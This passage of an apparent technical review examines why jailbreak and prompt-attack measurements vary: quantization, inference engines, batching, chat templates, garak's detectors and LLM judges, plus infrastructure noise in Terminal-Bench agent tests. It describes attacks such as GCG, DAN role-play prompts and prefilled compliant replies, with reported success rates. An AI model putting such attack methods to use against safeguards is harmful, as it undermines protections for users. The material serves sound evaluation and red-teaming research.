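The team repeated the secret-key test on copies of open models stored at different precisions. An unquantized model typically uses 16 bits for each weight. A 4-bit copy rounds each weight to one of 16 levels.

| Precision | CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | Llama 2 7B, Ollama | Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit | 69.52% | 67.35% | 1.61% | 13.88% | 32.33% |
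| 3-bit | 40.95% | 70.41% | 8.05% | 17.35% | 22.59% |
| 4-bit | 15.49% | 58.16% | 4.02% | 29.59% | 16.87% |
| 5-bit | 18.61% | 62.24% | 6.04% | 25.51% | 18.37% |
| 6-bit | 15.69% | 61.22% | 6.64% | 7.24% | 11.35% |
| 8-bit | 14.29% | 63.27% | 5.73% | 6.64% | 10.04% |
| Unquantized | 18.21% | 19.39% | 6.14% | 11.22% | 21.18% |

Evertz and colleagues note that the 2-bit and 3-bit copies appear more vulnerable. That holds for CodeLlama and Llama 3.1, but the 2-bit copy of Llama 2 from Ollama revealed the key least often of all. Heavy quantization may have damaged that model too much for it to follow the attack. Milder quantization has no consistent effect either, since the 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 revealed the key about half as often as the original.

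The gap between sources was largest for CodeLlama at 8 bits, where attacks succeeded 14% of the time with Ollama's copy and 63% of the time with TheBloke's. The paper calls both "inference engines", but TheBloke is a Hugging Face account that publishes quantized model files. Rounding to 8 bits changes the weights very little, so precision alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The two copies may have had different prompt formats or run in different programs, but the experiment did not vary these separately.

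Some configurations also appear to have had far fewer than 1,000 attempts, judging by the percentages. All seven CodeLlama rates for TheBloke are exact fractions of 98 (63.27% is 62 out of 98), while those for Ollama fit a total of 994. With 98 attempts, chance can easily move a rate by ten points in either direction, so the smaller differences in that column are meaningless, but chance could not produce a gap of almost 50 points. Evertz and colleagues present the results as illustrations of what can happen rather than as general estimates.

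Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, isolated the effect of rounding much better by giving three small chat models and their quantized copies the same 400 jailbreak prompts and comparing the replies prompt by prompt. The original Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of the prompts and its 4-bit copy with 34.8%. The copy refused 54 prompts that the original had answered, and answered 13 that the original had refused. If rounding had flipped answers at random, a split this lopsided would occur less than once in a million experiments. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

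By contrast, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 3B produced harmful content more often than the original, but only under a different attack. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, the original continued into harmful content for 18.0% of requests and the 4-bit copy for 24.2%.

To test whether any disturbance of the same size would have this effect, Kaya replaced the rounding errors with random ones. Across several such versions, the average change was close to zero. When the real rounding errors were halved, Llama complied 5.8 points less often than the original, a little over half of the full drop. Another common 4-bit format, Q4_K_M from the program llama.cpp, left both models' rates roughly unchanged. Test reports should therefore identify the exact model file, because "4-bit" is too vague.

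### Model versions missing from 72 papers

Evertz and colleagues also checked how often researchers report such details. Fifteen reviewers examined 72 papers on language models and security, published in 2023 and 2024 at eight leading security and software engineering conferences. Two of them checked each paper for nine pitfalls, such as test data the model may have seen in training, inputs cut off because they were too long, and conclusions about one model drawn from tests of another.

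Every paper had at least one pitfall. The most common was an imprecise description of the model, which affected 53 papers (73.6%) throughout and another nine in part. None of these 62 papers discussed the problem. Across all nine pitfalls, the papers discussed only 15.7% of the cases that the reviewers considered present or likely.

The survey counts risks rather than wrong results. A paper's conclusion may still be right even if the model version is unclear. Researchers can't always avoid a pitfall such as unknown training data, but naming the model is much easier. Evertz and colleagues recommend reporting the prompt format, the sampling settings, and the model's exact version and date of access, or the commit hash and quantization level for open models.

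### The same weights on six engines

The same model weights can give different jailbreak results depending on the inference engine, the program that runs the model. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran identical unquantized models on five engines and on Hugging Face's transformers library, which served as the reference, using the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. On a DeepSeek reasoning model with seven billion parameters, attacks succeeded 42.9% of the time with Ollama and 51.8% with vLLM. The other four programs gave rates between 47.1% and 48.9%. Llama 3.1 8B had a rate of 2% on all six, perhaps because it refused most of the requests too firmly for small changes to matter.

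Pape and colleagues looked for the causes of such differences using mathematics and science questions instead of jailbreaks. Their findings therefore do not directly explain the 8.9-point gap, but they show where an engine can affect the processing between the prompt and the reply.

**Chat template.** A language model receives one continuous sequence of text, so the software has to mark where the system prompt, the user's message and the reply begin. A chat template specifies these markers and sometimes adds a default system message. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, tested the effect on GCG, an attack that appends a string of tokens to a request and keeps altering the string to make a compliant reply more likely. They attacked Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable set-ups, changing one detail of the first at a time:

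| Set-up | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Meta's template, strict token filter, 16-bit weights | 77% |
| Hugging Face's template | 85% |
| Token filter from the nanoGCG tool | 78% |
| Non-ASCII characters allowed | 73% |
| 8-bit weights | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

The token filter determines which tokens the attack may use. A carelessly written filter lets the attack insert special markers that an ordinary user could not type, so it may find jailbreaks that would not work in practice.

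Some of these differences could be due to chance. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes in 150 prompts are compatible with a true rate from 41.7% to 58.3%, and many jailbreak tests use no more prompts than that. A four-point gap in their table is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. The 30-point fall without a system message is much harder to attribute to chance, and it could easily happen unintentionally if one engine inserts a default system message and another doesn't.

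The tokenizer converts the finished text into numbered tokens, and an engine may add extra ones. Pape and colleagues prepared the prompts themselves and set Ollama to leave them unchanged, but it still added a beginning-of-text token. Removing that token raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 74.3% to 82.6%.

GCG tries to make a model begin its reply with a particular sequence of tokens. In another experiment, Beyer and colleagues found that overlooking a whitespace token in that sequence reduced the attack's success on Llama 2 by 28%. Such errors are hard to notice because the software drops many whitespace characters when it turns tokens back into text, so the printed reply looks normal.

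**Sampling settings.** At each step, the model assigns a score to every possible next token, and the engine uses these scores to pick one. Testers normally set the temperature but may leave other settings at their defaults. Ollama applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. Turning it off raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy on the mathematics problems from 61.9% to 73.5%. The penalty may have lowered accuracy so much because long reasoning often has to repeat numbers and terms. In the secret-key test, a penalty that also covered the prompt could make the model look more secure by making it less likely to repeat the key.

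A tester can correct all of these settings once they know about them. The small numerical differences that remain are harder to remove.

### How a rounding error changes a reply

Computers store most numbers in a model with a limited number of digits and round after each calculation, so the order of an addition can change its result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 10.0 and four copies of 0.04. If it starts with the large number, each step gives 10.04, which it rounds back to 10.0:

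```
10.0 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04              =  10.0
10.0 + (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 10.16    →  10.2
```

If it adds the small numbers first, they come to 0.16 and the total rounds to 10.2. The exact answer is 10.16.

Suppose this total is the model's score for starting its reply with "Sure", and the score for "Sorry" is 10.1. At temperature zero, the engine always picks the token with the highest score, so it picks "Sorry" with the first order of addition and "Sure" with the second. Because each later word depends on the words before it, the reply that starts with "Sorry" is likely to continue as a refusal and the other as an answer to the forbidden question.

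Real engines keep more digits than this in many of their calculations, so the errors are usually far smaller and change a token only if two candidates have almost the same score. But a long reply has hundreds of tokens, and a different choice at one near-tie can change the rest of the reply. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the problem is worst in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

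Engines implement calculations differently, so they add numbers in different orders. Some also reuse saved computations for the start of a prompt, which changes how the sums are grouped. Pape and colleagues found that turning off this reuse raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy on 198 science questions by 3.5 points in Ollama but lowered it by half a point, or one question, in llama.cpp.

### A thousand identical questions at temperature zero

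The order of addition can also change from one request to the next on the same server. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this mainly to batching. A server usually groups requests that arrive at about the same time and processes them together. The GPU programs that do the calculations, called kernels, split sums differently for small and large batches because that is faster. If exactly the same requests arrive together again, each gets the same reply as before. But users can't see or control who else is using the server, so to them the replies seem to vary at random.

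The company asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It received 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 replies began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". The larger group then split at later tokens.

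To fix this, Thinking Machines wrote kernels that add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical, but generation was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with vLLM's normal settings and 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels. An improved version took 42 seconds, about 1.6 times as long as normal. That slowdown is acceptable for many security tests, though expensive for a commercial service with millions of users. The kernels also don't guarantee the same numbers on a different GPU or PyTorch version, so a tester still has to record both.

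### Few measurements of refusals

A different description of Feynman's birthplace is harmless, but in an AI security test, a similar change could turn a refusal into a harmful answer. Few experiments have measured how often this happens.

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, sent the same prompts to three small models in batches of different sizes. An automatic scorer's labels changed for 0.51% of the safety prompts and 0.14% of ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions. Kadadekar then read 63 of the changed cases and found only 17 real changes of behaviour. In most of the others, the model had refused both times in different words and the scorer had mislabelled one of the refusals. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, or less than one reply in 200.

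In a larger experiment with 15 models, the rate ranged from zero to 2.39% depending on the model, though the labels were not checked manually. In that experiment, 159 replies changed from compliance to refusal and 81 changed from refusal to compliance. In a third experiment, which varied the other requests in the batch, 28 of 31 changes were towards unsafe replies. Batching therefore did not consistently make these small models safer or less safe.

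Kadadekar also reran 55 of the cases where a label had changed in the first experiment. The label changed again in 22 of them with vLLM's normal kernels, and in none with kernels whose results don't depend on the batch size. This is good evidence that batching caused those 22 changes, although the test covered only one version of vLLM on one type of GPU.

Pape and colleagues compared engines and Kadadekar compared batch sizes, but neither compared two releases of the same engine. Someone who updates vLLM between two jailbreak tests therefore has little published evidence of how much the update alone might change the result.

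### What repetition averages out

Random variation and a systematic shift can look the same in a single pair of tests. Suppose each of 200 attempts has a 30% chance of success. The expected total is 60, but about 95% of tests would give between 47 and 73 successes. A fall from 60 to 54 after a software update is therefore little evidence that anything has changed. If the tester runs the test ten times, the overall rate will probably lie between 28% and 32%.

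Suppose the update really has lowered the chance of success to 24%, for example because the new version inserts a different system message. Repeating the test ten times will give a more precise estimate of the new rate, close to 24%, but will not recover the old one.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) shows how much random variation testers should expect. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, 13% to 24% of the requests received different labels across the five seeds at temperature 1, and 5% to 12% still did at temperature zero. Some of these differences came from the language model that judged the replies. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the result of repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. Larsen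 therefore recommends one reply per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

When every run gives the same reply, repeating a prompt adds no information, and a tester learns more from new prompts. Kaya generated 100 replies twice from the same unquantized weights at temperature zero and got identical text both times. New prompts also average out the random effects of mild quantization. In Kaya's experiment with a supplied opening, the 8-bit copies changed the label for 3% to 10% of prompts, but the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out, so the overall rates hardly moved.

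The differences between engines did not cancel out in the same way. Pape and colleagues repeated their jailbreak test with twelve seeds, and the average for each engine was stable to within about a point. More runs would only have confirmed that Ollama and vLLM gave different rates. To find out whether a new result comes from the model or the software, a tester needs to run both versions of the model in both environments, which is called a crossed design.

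With a commercial model, the provider chooses the serving engine and may change it without notice. Pape and colleagues suggest that providers attach a "system fingerprint" to each reply, a code that changes whenever the serving software does. Where a provider offers one, the tester should save it with the reply, since it may be the only record that the environment changed.

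## The garak scanner: results that depend on the scorer

A test result can also change after the target has replied, because the scorer is software with its own versions and settings. Garak, one of the fourteen tools in BlackIce, makes this easy to study because it has many scorers and saves the replies they score.

NVIDIA's garak consists of several kinds of plug-in. Version 0.18.0 has more than 190 probes, which send prompts that try to make the target fail. A generator passes the prompts to the target, and a detector checks each reply for the failure the probe tried to cause. Optional "buffs" alter prompts before garak sends them, for example by translating them. An evaluator turns the detectors' scores into results.

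Suppose a tester runs a probe from the "dan" family, whose jailbreaks tell a chatbot to play DAN, a character who can "do anything now". Garak sends each prompt five times by default because replies vary. The probe's primary detector, and any extended detectors, then score each reply from 0 to 1. According to garak's *Scan evaluation*, the default evaluator counts a score of 0.5 or higher as a hit, meaning a successful attack. The pass rate is the share of replies without a hit, so a pass rate of 70% means an attack success rate of 30%.

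Garak's *FAQ* answers "No" to the question of whether the results are scientifically valid, because scores from different probes have no common scale. A tester can still compare two models on the same probe if both runs use the same detector.

### Word lists, classifiers and language models

Garak has more than one detector for checking whether a model refused. One of them, MitigationBypass, looks for typical refusal phrases and reports a hit if it finds none, so a refusal in unfamiliar words or a meaningless reply can count as a successful attack. According to garak's reference pages, the phrases come from ChatGPT refusals in a dataset used to train Vicuna, an early family of open chatbots.

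ModernBERTRefusal instead uses a classifier trained on about 19,900 synthetic examples. Garak loads the classifier from Hugging Face, and the default settings specify its name but no commit hash. If NVIDIA uploaded new weights under that name, two testers with the same version of garak could score the same reply differently. Storing the downloaded classifier in the container image prevents this.

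Garak can also use a language model to judge the replies. If the judge runs behind a commercial API, the tester can't store a copy of it.

Two detectors on the same probe may also look for different things. dan.DAN searches for the marker "[DAN]", which some jailbreaks tell the model to print. In garak's calibration data from May 2025, the same reference models had an average pass rate on one set of stored jailbreaks of 100% with this detector and 67% with MitigationBypass. A model can answer a forbidden question without printing the marker, so a perfect score from dan.DAN does not mean the model refused.

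### The same 100 replies under two detectors

An invented example shows how a new detector can change the attack success rate. A tester has 100 stored replies, of which 30 give harmful help and 70 are refusals. The old detector is a word list and the new one is a classifier:

| Type of reply | Replies | Hits with word list | Hits with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal in familiar words | 49 | 0 | 0 |
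| Refusal in unfamiliar words | 21 | 21 | 3 |
| Harmful answer without an apology | 24 | 24 | 23 |
| Harmful answer after an apology | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 45 | 31 |

The reported attack success rate falls from 45% to 31%, even though the replies are identical. Someone who saw only the two rates might conclude that the model had become much safer.

The detectors disagree on 24 replies, but the rate changes by only 14 points because the classifier removes 19 hits and adds five. Two detectors could disagree on many replies and still report the same rate. The tester can start by reading the 24 disputed replies to find out which detector is better, though both detectors may also be wrong about replies they agree on.

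NVIDIA tests many of garak's detectors against replies with known labels. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* ranks them by F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reported hits that are real) and recall (the share of real hits that the detector finds):

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

In the example, the word list has a precision of 24/45, or 53%, and a recall of 24/30, or 80%. Its F1 score is 0.64, which NVIDIA calls "good", yet it gives an attack success rate of 45% when the true rate is 30%. The classifier has an F1 score of 0.92, or "excellent", and its attack success rate is off by one percentage point.

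### Disagreement in 22 of 25 attack categories

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in garak 0.13.2. They ran 25 attack categories against Mistral-Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with up to 100 prompts per category. They ran each scan three times at temperature zero, which produced about 23,000 replies. They scored the replies with garak's default detectors and also with the language model Grok-4.1, which was given general instructions on what counts as a successful attack.

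In 22 categories, Grok and the default detectors disagreed on more than 5% of the replies, the team's chosen threshold. In six of those, they disagreed on more than half. The count of 22 may be slightly too high, because in two of the categories both scorers matched the team's reference labels so often that they could have disagreed on at most about 2% of the replies.

Disagreement between scorers does not show which one is right, so the team needed reference labels. They had another language model, GPT-5.2, label the replies without seeing the earlier verdicts. They gave it each probe's goal and a procedure for checking whether the reply had met that goal. The paper's first author then labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. This check is weak evidence about any single category because it covered only about eight replies in each.

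By GPT-5.2's labels, the default detectors were right 72% of the time on average and Grok 89%. The results varied widely between categories:

| Attack category | Default detector | Grok-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing false claims | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| Writing malware | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Departing from a repetition task | 37.0% | 100.0% |
| Discussing controversial topics | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| Following encoded instructions | 71.7% | 73.7% |
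| Reproducing training data | 88.0% | 79.0% |

The improvement from 72% to 89% came from replacing the default detectors with Grok. The improvement may be partly overstated, because two language models with similar instructions can make the same mistakes. With encoded text, for example, GPT-5.2 sometimes counted a partial decoding as a success when the human reviewer did not. But shared mistakes are unlikely to explain the large gap for malware, where GPT-4o and Microsoft's Phi-4 also agreed with GPT-5.2 far more often than the default detector did.

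Accuracy peaked at 89.9% when the team replaced 17 of the 22 default detectors with Grok. The default detectors beat Grok in four categories. Using Grok for all 22 added $5.25 to the cost of a scan. For controversial topics, neither scorer agreed with GPT-5.2 much more than half the time. Erez and colleagues suggest that such a result may mean the attack has no clear definition of success.

They also report that attack success rates can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction. This range comes from comparing Grok's scores with GPT-5.2's, not with those of garak's default detectors. For each category, the team took the share of replies that the two models scored differently, then added it to and subtracted it from the success rate based on Grok's scores. For example, if that rate is 40% and the models disagree on 20% of the replies, the range is 20% to 60%.

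That is a worst case, because it assumes that every disagreement moves the rate in the same direction. In the invented example above, 24 disagreements moved it by 14 points. But 33 points may not be the widest range in the data, because Grok's 59.5% agreement on controversial topics would give a range of 40.5 points in either direction.

### Judges at temperature zero

A language model used as a scorer may also give different verdicts on the same reply. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) tested this with aisev, an open-source safety test program from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The program called its judge without specifying a temperature, so the provider used its default of 1.0. Tamba chose seven replies close to the line between pass and fail and had the judge score them repeatedly. Over 20 runs, the verdicts on a single reply could split almost evenly.

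Setting the judge's temperature to zero reduced the problem but did not remove it. Across 690 calls to models from two providers, one or two of the seven replies still received different verdicts. At temperature zero, the judge can choose only the most likely token at each step, but the order of calculations on the provider's servers can change which token that is. Anthropic has also dropped the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, so testers who use those models as judges can't set it to zero.

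Tamba deliberately picked borderline replies, so most verdicts should be more stable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), the rate at temperature 0 ranged from 0.13% for a Claude Haiku model to 5–10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reached about 40% on close calls. Both papers cover language-model judges in general rather than judges of attacks.

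Running the same judge several times averages out these random changes but, as with the target's replies, does not correct a consistent error. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, 12 of 15 expected rankings between pairs of models held up in every rerun of the main judge, but only eight held up under all four judges. A tester who reran only the main judge would have been too confident in the four rankings that did not hold up under the other judges.

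### What changes between garak versions

Erez and colleagues compared different scorers within one release of garak. The release notes and code changes show that upgrades can alter the scoring, but the comparison does not show how much an ordinary upgrade changes a score, since a new release may leave most detectors unchanged or correct only a few rare mistakes.

In version 0.10.0, for example, garak's developers updated MitigationBypass's list of refusal phrases. On a fixed set of replies, adding a phrase to the list can only lower the attack success rate, and removing one can only raise it. NVIDIA's (2025) notes for version 0.12.0 list a bug fix that turned on extended detectors by default and changed the default payloads (the texts to be encoded) for encoding attacks. After that upgrade, a scan with default settings could send different prompts and score the replies with more detectors.

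A later change to the summary scores is easier to work through. Garak groups related probes into families and used to report the mean score for each family. In a March 2026 update to the documentation, Martin (2026) notes that it now reports the lower quartile, the value that separates the lowest quarter of the scores from the rest. These invented pass rates are for two models on a family of five probes:

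| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rates | 100%, 95%, 90%, 60%, 30% | 70%, 70%, 70%, 70%, 70% |
| Mean | 75% | 70% |
| Lower quartile | 60% | 70% |

Model A looks safer under the old method and model B looks safer under the new one, even though the replies and the detectors' verdicts are the same. The lower quartile is a reasonable choice for a security scanner because good results on some probes can't hide poor results on others as easily. But a chart that combines family scores from before and after the change would show a drop for model A that came only from the new scoring method. Martin also mentions that many probe families have new names, which makes it harder to match old results with new ones.

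The number of replies per prompt can also affect the outcome. NVIDIA's instructions from late 2024 give a default of ten, compared with five today. Garak marks a probe as failed if even one reply is a hit, so more replies make a failure more likely, although the expected attack success rate stays the same. If a probe has a single prompt that succeeds 10% of the time, the chance of at least one hit is 65% with ten replies and 41% with five.

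Other updates have much smaller effects. Garak also reports a relative score, which *Calibration* defines as the number of standard deviations between a model's pass rate and the average of a reference group. In May 2025, the developers revised the reference data, and the average pass rate for one DAN jailbreak rose from 37.8% to 40.5%. A model with a pass rate of 40% would have gone from 0.05 standard deviations above average to 0.01 below, and garak would label both scores "competitive".

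Automatic updates can affect scorers outside garak too. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) examines commercial services that rate how toxic a text is. Providers often retrain these services, including the widely used Perspective API. If a researcher compares a new toxicity score with one copied from an older paper, the two scores may therefore come from different versions of the scorer.

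Garak users can measure the effect of an upgrade because each scan's report contains the prompts, replies and scores. They first rerun the old detector on the stored replies. A detector that matches against a word list should reproduce every score exactly. *Exact on Paper* (2026) describes a similar check on a different kind of test, in which rescoring 10,140 stored results with a deterministic grader changed none of them. Users then run the new detector on the same replies, and any further difference comes from the detector or the software it needs.

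This works less well for attacks that use a judge's verdicts to choose the next prompt. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), for example, drops unpromising prompts and develops the others. In June 2025, NVIDIA's developers accepted new instructions for a refusal judge that, as far as they could tell, only TAP used. If the original scan had used a new judge, TAP might have sent different prompts, and the stored replies don't include the target's answers to those.

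The UK's AI Security Institute numbers its tests in a way that makes such changes easier to spot. In its *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time*, each test has a version such as 3-A. The number goes up when a change to the scoring, data, prompts or time limits could affect results, and the letter changes when only the way of starting the test is different. Results from 3-A and 3-B are therefore comparable, but those from 3-A and 4-A may not be. Garak's version number doesn't make this distinction, so its users have to read the release notes or rescore their stored replies.

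## Terminal-Bench: computing resources and outside changes in agent tests

A tester can rescore a chatbot's stored replies because they are finished text. An agent, like those in AIRTBench, also installs packages, runs programs and reads their output before choosing its next step. This makes the container part of the task, so a missing package or a tight memory limit can make the agent fail.

Terminal-Bench is a benchmark that tests agents on general command-line work, such as compiling a program or speeding up a database query. It does not measure security, but researchers have run experiments on its environment, and security tests of agents work in much the same way. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent works on its own over many steps inside isolated virtual machines.

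*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides a Terminal-Bench task into five parts. The agent receives a written instruction and a container started from a Docker image. The task also has a reference solution that is known to work, grading code that runs after the agent stops, and limits on processor use, memory and time. The agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the program that lets the model run commands and shows it the output.

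### Memory limits in six settings

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, began when the company ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own cluster and got scores that did not match the public leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of which had nothing to do with the model's ability.

The cause was the way the cluster enforced memory and processor limits. Container software has two separate settings, a guaranteed allocation that it reserves for the container and a hard limit at which it kills the container. Terminal-Bench recommended a single figure for each resource in each task, and Anthropic's cluster used that figure for both settings. For a task with a recommended 2 GB of memory, the choices might look like this:

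```
                 reserved    container killed above
strict (1x)      2 GB        2 GB
3x limit         2 GB        6 GB
uncapped         2 GB        no limit
```

Suppose the agent compiles a program that needs 2.2 GB for one second. The strict setting kills the container and ends the attempt, while the other two let it continue. The company that hosted the containers for the official leaderboard allowed such brief peaks, which made the tests easier for agents there.

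Anthropic then ran the benchmark in six settings, from strict to uncapped, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks:

| Setting | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict |
|---|---|---|
| Strict (1x) | 5.8% | |
| 3x limit | 2.1% | about 2 points higher |
| Uncapped | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Increasing resources to as much as three times the recommended amount mainly reduced errors. The error rate fell by 3.7 percentage points, but the change in the success rate was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.40). Most of the attempts that had crashed under the strict setting would have failed anyway.

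Above that level, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, this would explain less than half of the rise. Anthropic attributes the rest to approaches that work only with plenty of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test programs. In one task, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing the usual Python data science packages, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory.

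A tight limit therefore favours agents that use few resources, while a generous one favours agents that make good use of a large computer. Both abilities are reasonable to measure, but the two scores are not interchangeable. In a security test, an agent might run out of memory while installing an analysis tool. The harness would record a failed attack, and the model would look less dangerous than it would be if an attacker ran it on a bigger machine.

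Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the guaranteed resource allocation and the hard limit, and suggests setting the hard limit for Terminal-Bench 2.0 at three times the recommended figure. This is sensible, although a p-value of 0.40 does not rule out a real gain of one or two points from the extra resources. The company also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than three points unless the set-ups match.

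The effect was in the same direction for other Anthropic models, but the company has not rigorously tested other developers' models. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix reported bugs in software projects. When Anthropic gave agents up to five times the usual memory on 227 problems, with ten attempts at each, the success rate rose by 1.54 percentage points. A smaller effect is plausible because SWE-bench tasks need less memory, but Anthropic reports no significance test for this result.

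### Outside changes in 12 of 89 tasks

Terminal-Bench 2.0 had other problems besides its recommended limits. People and language models had reviewed its 89 tasks before release, yet within months the benchmark had more than 50 open reports of faulty tasks. Buchanan and colleagues had AI agents compare each task with such reports and with records of earlier attempts, then propose repairs for human maintainers to accept or reject. The team found defects in 28 tasks and released the repaired benchmark as version 2.1.

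In 16 of the 28 tasks, the instruction and the grading code disagreed. For example, one grader required the agent to leave a database file unchanged byte for byte, which the instruction did not mention. Eight tasks had limits or other environment settings that could make even a correct solution fail. The remaining type of defect, environment drift, which the team calls task drift, affected 12 tasks in which a package, a public API or a website had changed after the benchmark's release.

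Some tasks had two types of defect. The paper gives each task's pass rate across all agents before and after the repairs, and averaging those rates by type of defect separates outside changes from the other problems:

| Defects in the task | Tasks | Pass rate before | Pass rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading mismatch only | 8 | 31.0% | 57.3% |
| Grading mismatch and resources | 4 | 17.5% | 46.5% |
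| Grading mismatch and outside change | 4 | 37.5% | 54.6% |
| Resources only | 4 | 35.8% | 40.8% |
| Outside change only | 8 | 44.8% | 40.2% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from tasks with a grading mismatch, where agents had often found a valid solution that the grader rejected. In the eight tasks where an outside change was the only defect, the average pass rate fell slightly after repair.

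One typesetting task accounts for almost half of that fall. Its image no longer built properly, so the grading code had no correct answer to compare with and accepted wrong ones. After the repair, the pass rate dropped from 53.3% to 36.7%. In a security test, the same kind of fault would count failed attacks as successes. In four of the other seven tasks, the team changed only the reference solution. Agents don't see that solution, so the score differences on those tasks are probably due to chance.

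Outside changes may have had so little effect on scores because an agent can often work around them. If a download address no longer works, an agent can search for another instead of stopping as a fixed script would. The search takes time, which matters if the time limit is tight.

Buchanan and colleagues' AI auditors often disagreed about which tasks had drifted, so the team relied on a simpler check, rerunning the reference solution to see whether it still passed. The check detects an outside change only if the reference solution or the grading code depends on it. An agent may choose a different package that has changed, so 12 is probably an undercount. To repair a drifted task, the team removed the outside dependency where it could and otherwise pinned it.

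The team ran 19 agents on both versions. Individual scores rose by as much as 12 points, but the ranking stayed almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order). No agent moved more than three places. The faulty version would usually have been good enough to tell which of two agents was better, unless the two were close. But a company checking whether a model has crossed a fixed danger threshold needs the score itself, and a 12-point difference could change the result.

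The Chinese AI company Z.ai had released its own repaired version earlier. Buchanan and colleagues recount that Z.ai adapted all 89 images to Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold. It installed procps, for example, a standard set of tools for monitoring programs, because Claude Code crashed without it. Z.ai reports that the environment changes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. Version 2.1 has no scaffold-specific changes, so that every agent faces the same task. That makes the comparison fairer, but an agent may fail because its scaffold lacks a package that its users would normally have installed.

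### Time limits and version 4.0

Time limits affected some agents even more than memory limits did. More than half of the failed attempts on version 2.1 ran out of time. The share was 68% for agents using Claude Code and 18% for those using Google's Gemini CLI. Buchanan and colleagues left out infrastructure errors such as crashed containers and interrupted connections to model providers, which made up about 27% of all recorded attempts.

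With the normal time limits, GPT 5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard scaffold. When the team allowed up to 32 times as long, most of that gap disappeared. For GPT 5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Terminus-2 had mainly made the models slower, but a reader could not tell from the original scores whether they were slower or less capable.

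A slow connection to a commercial model uses up the same time. Anthropic's engineers noticed that success rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because the API responded more slowly when it was busy, but they did not measure this. If they are right, the same agent in an identical container could score lower on a busy afternoon than at night.

The maintainers have since given agents much more time. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has a flat limit of eight hours for every task, which the leading models rarely or never reach, according to its announcement. The maintainers chose the new resource limits by Anthropic's method, running the tasks with ample resources and then looking for settings that did not affect the scores.

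They also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. Two had become too easy, two led models to refuse, two had publicly available solutions, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems. Refusals are a particular problem for security tests because a model that declines an attack task for safety reasons and a model that cannot do it may both score zero.

The new version numbers show what users need to do with old results after an update:

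```
4.0.0 → 5.0.0   rerun      new tasks, prompts, tools or resource limits
4.0.0 → 4.1.0   regrade    corrected grading code
4.0.0 → 4.0.1   reuse      documentation, newly pinned dependencies
```

Like AISI's test versions, these numbers separate updates that can affect results from those that should not. But treating newly pinned dependencies as harmless is risky, because it is safe only if the pinned version is the one that earlier agents used. Suppose one agent took the test in May, a package changed in June, another agent took the test in July, and the maintainers pinned the package in August. The two agents worked in different environments, and pinning the package afterwards does not make their scores comparable.

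### Identical agents with different scores

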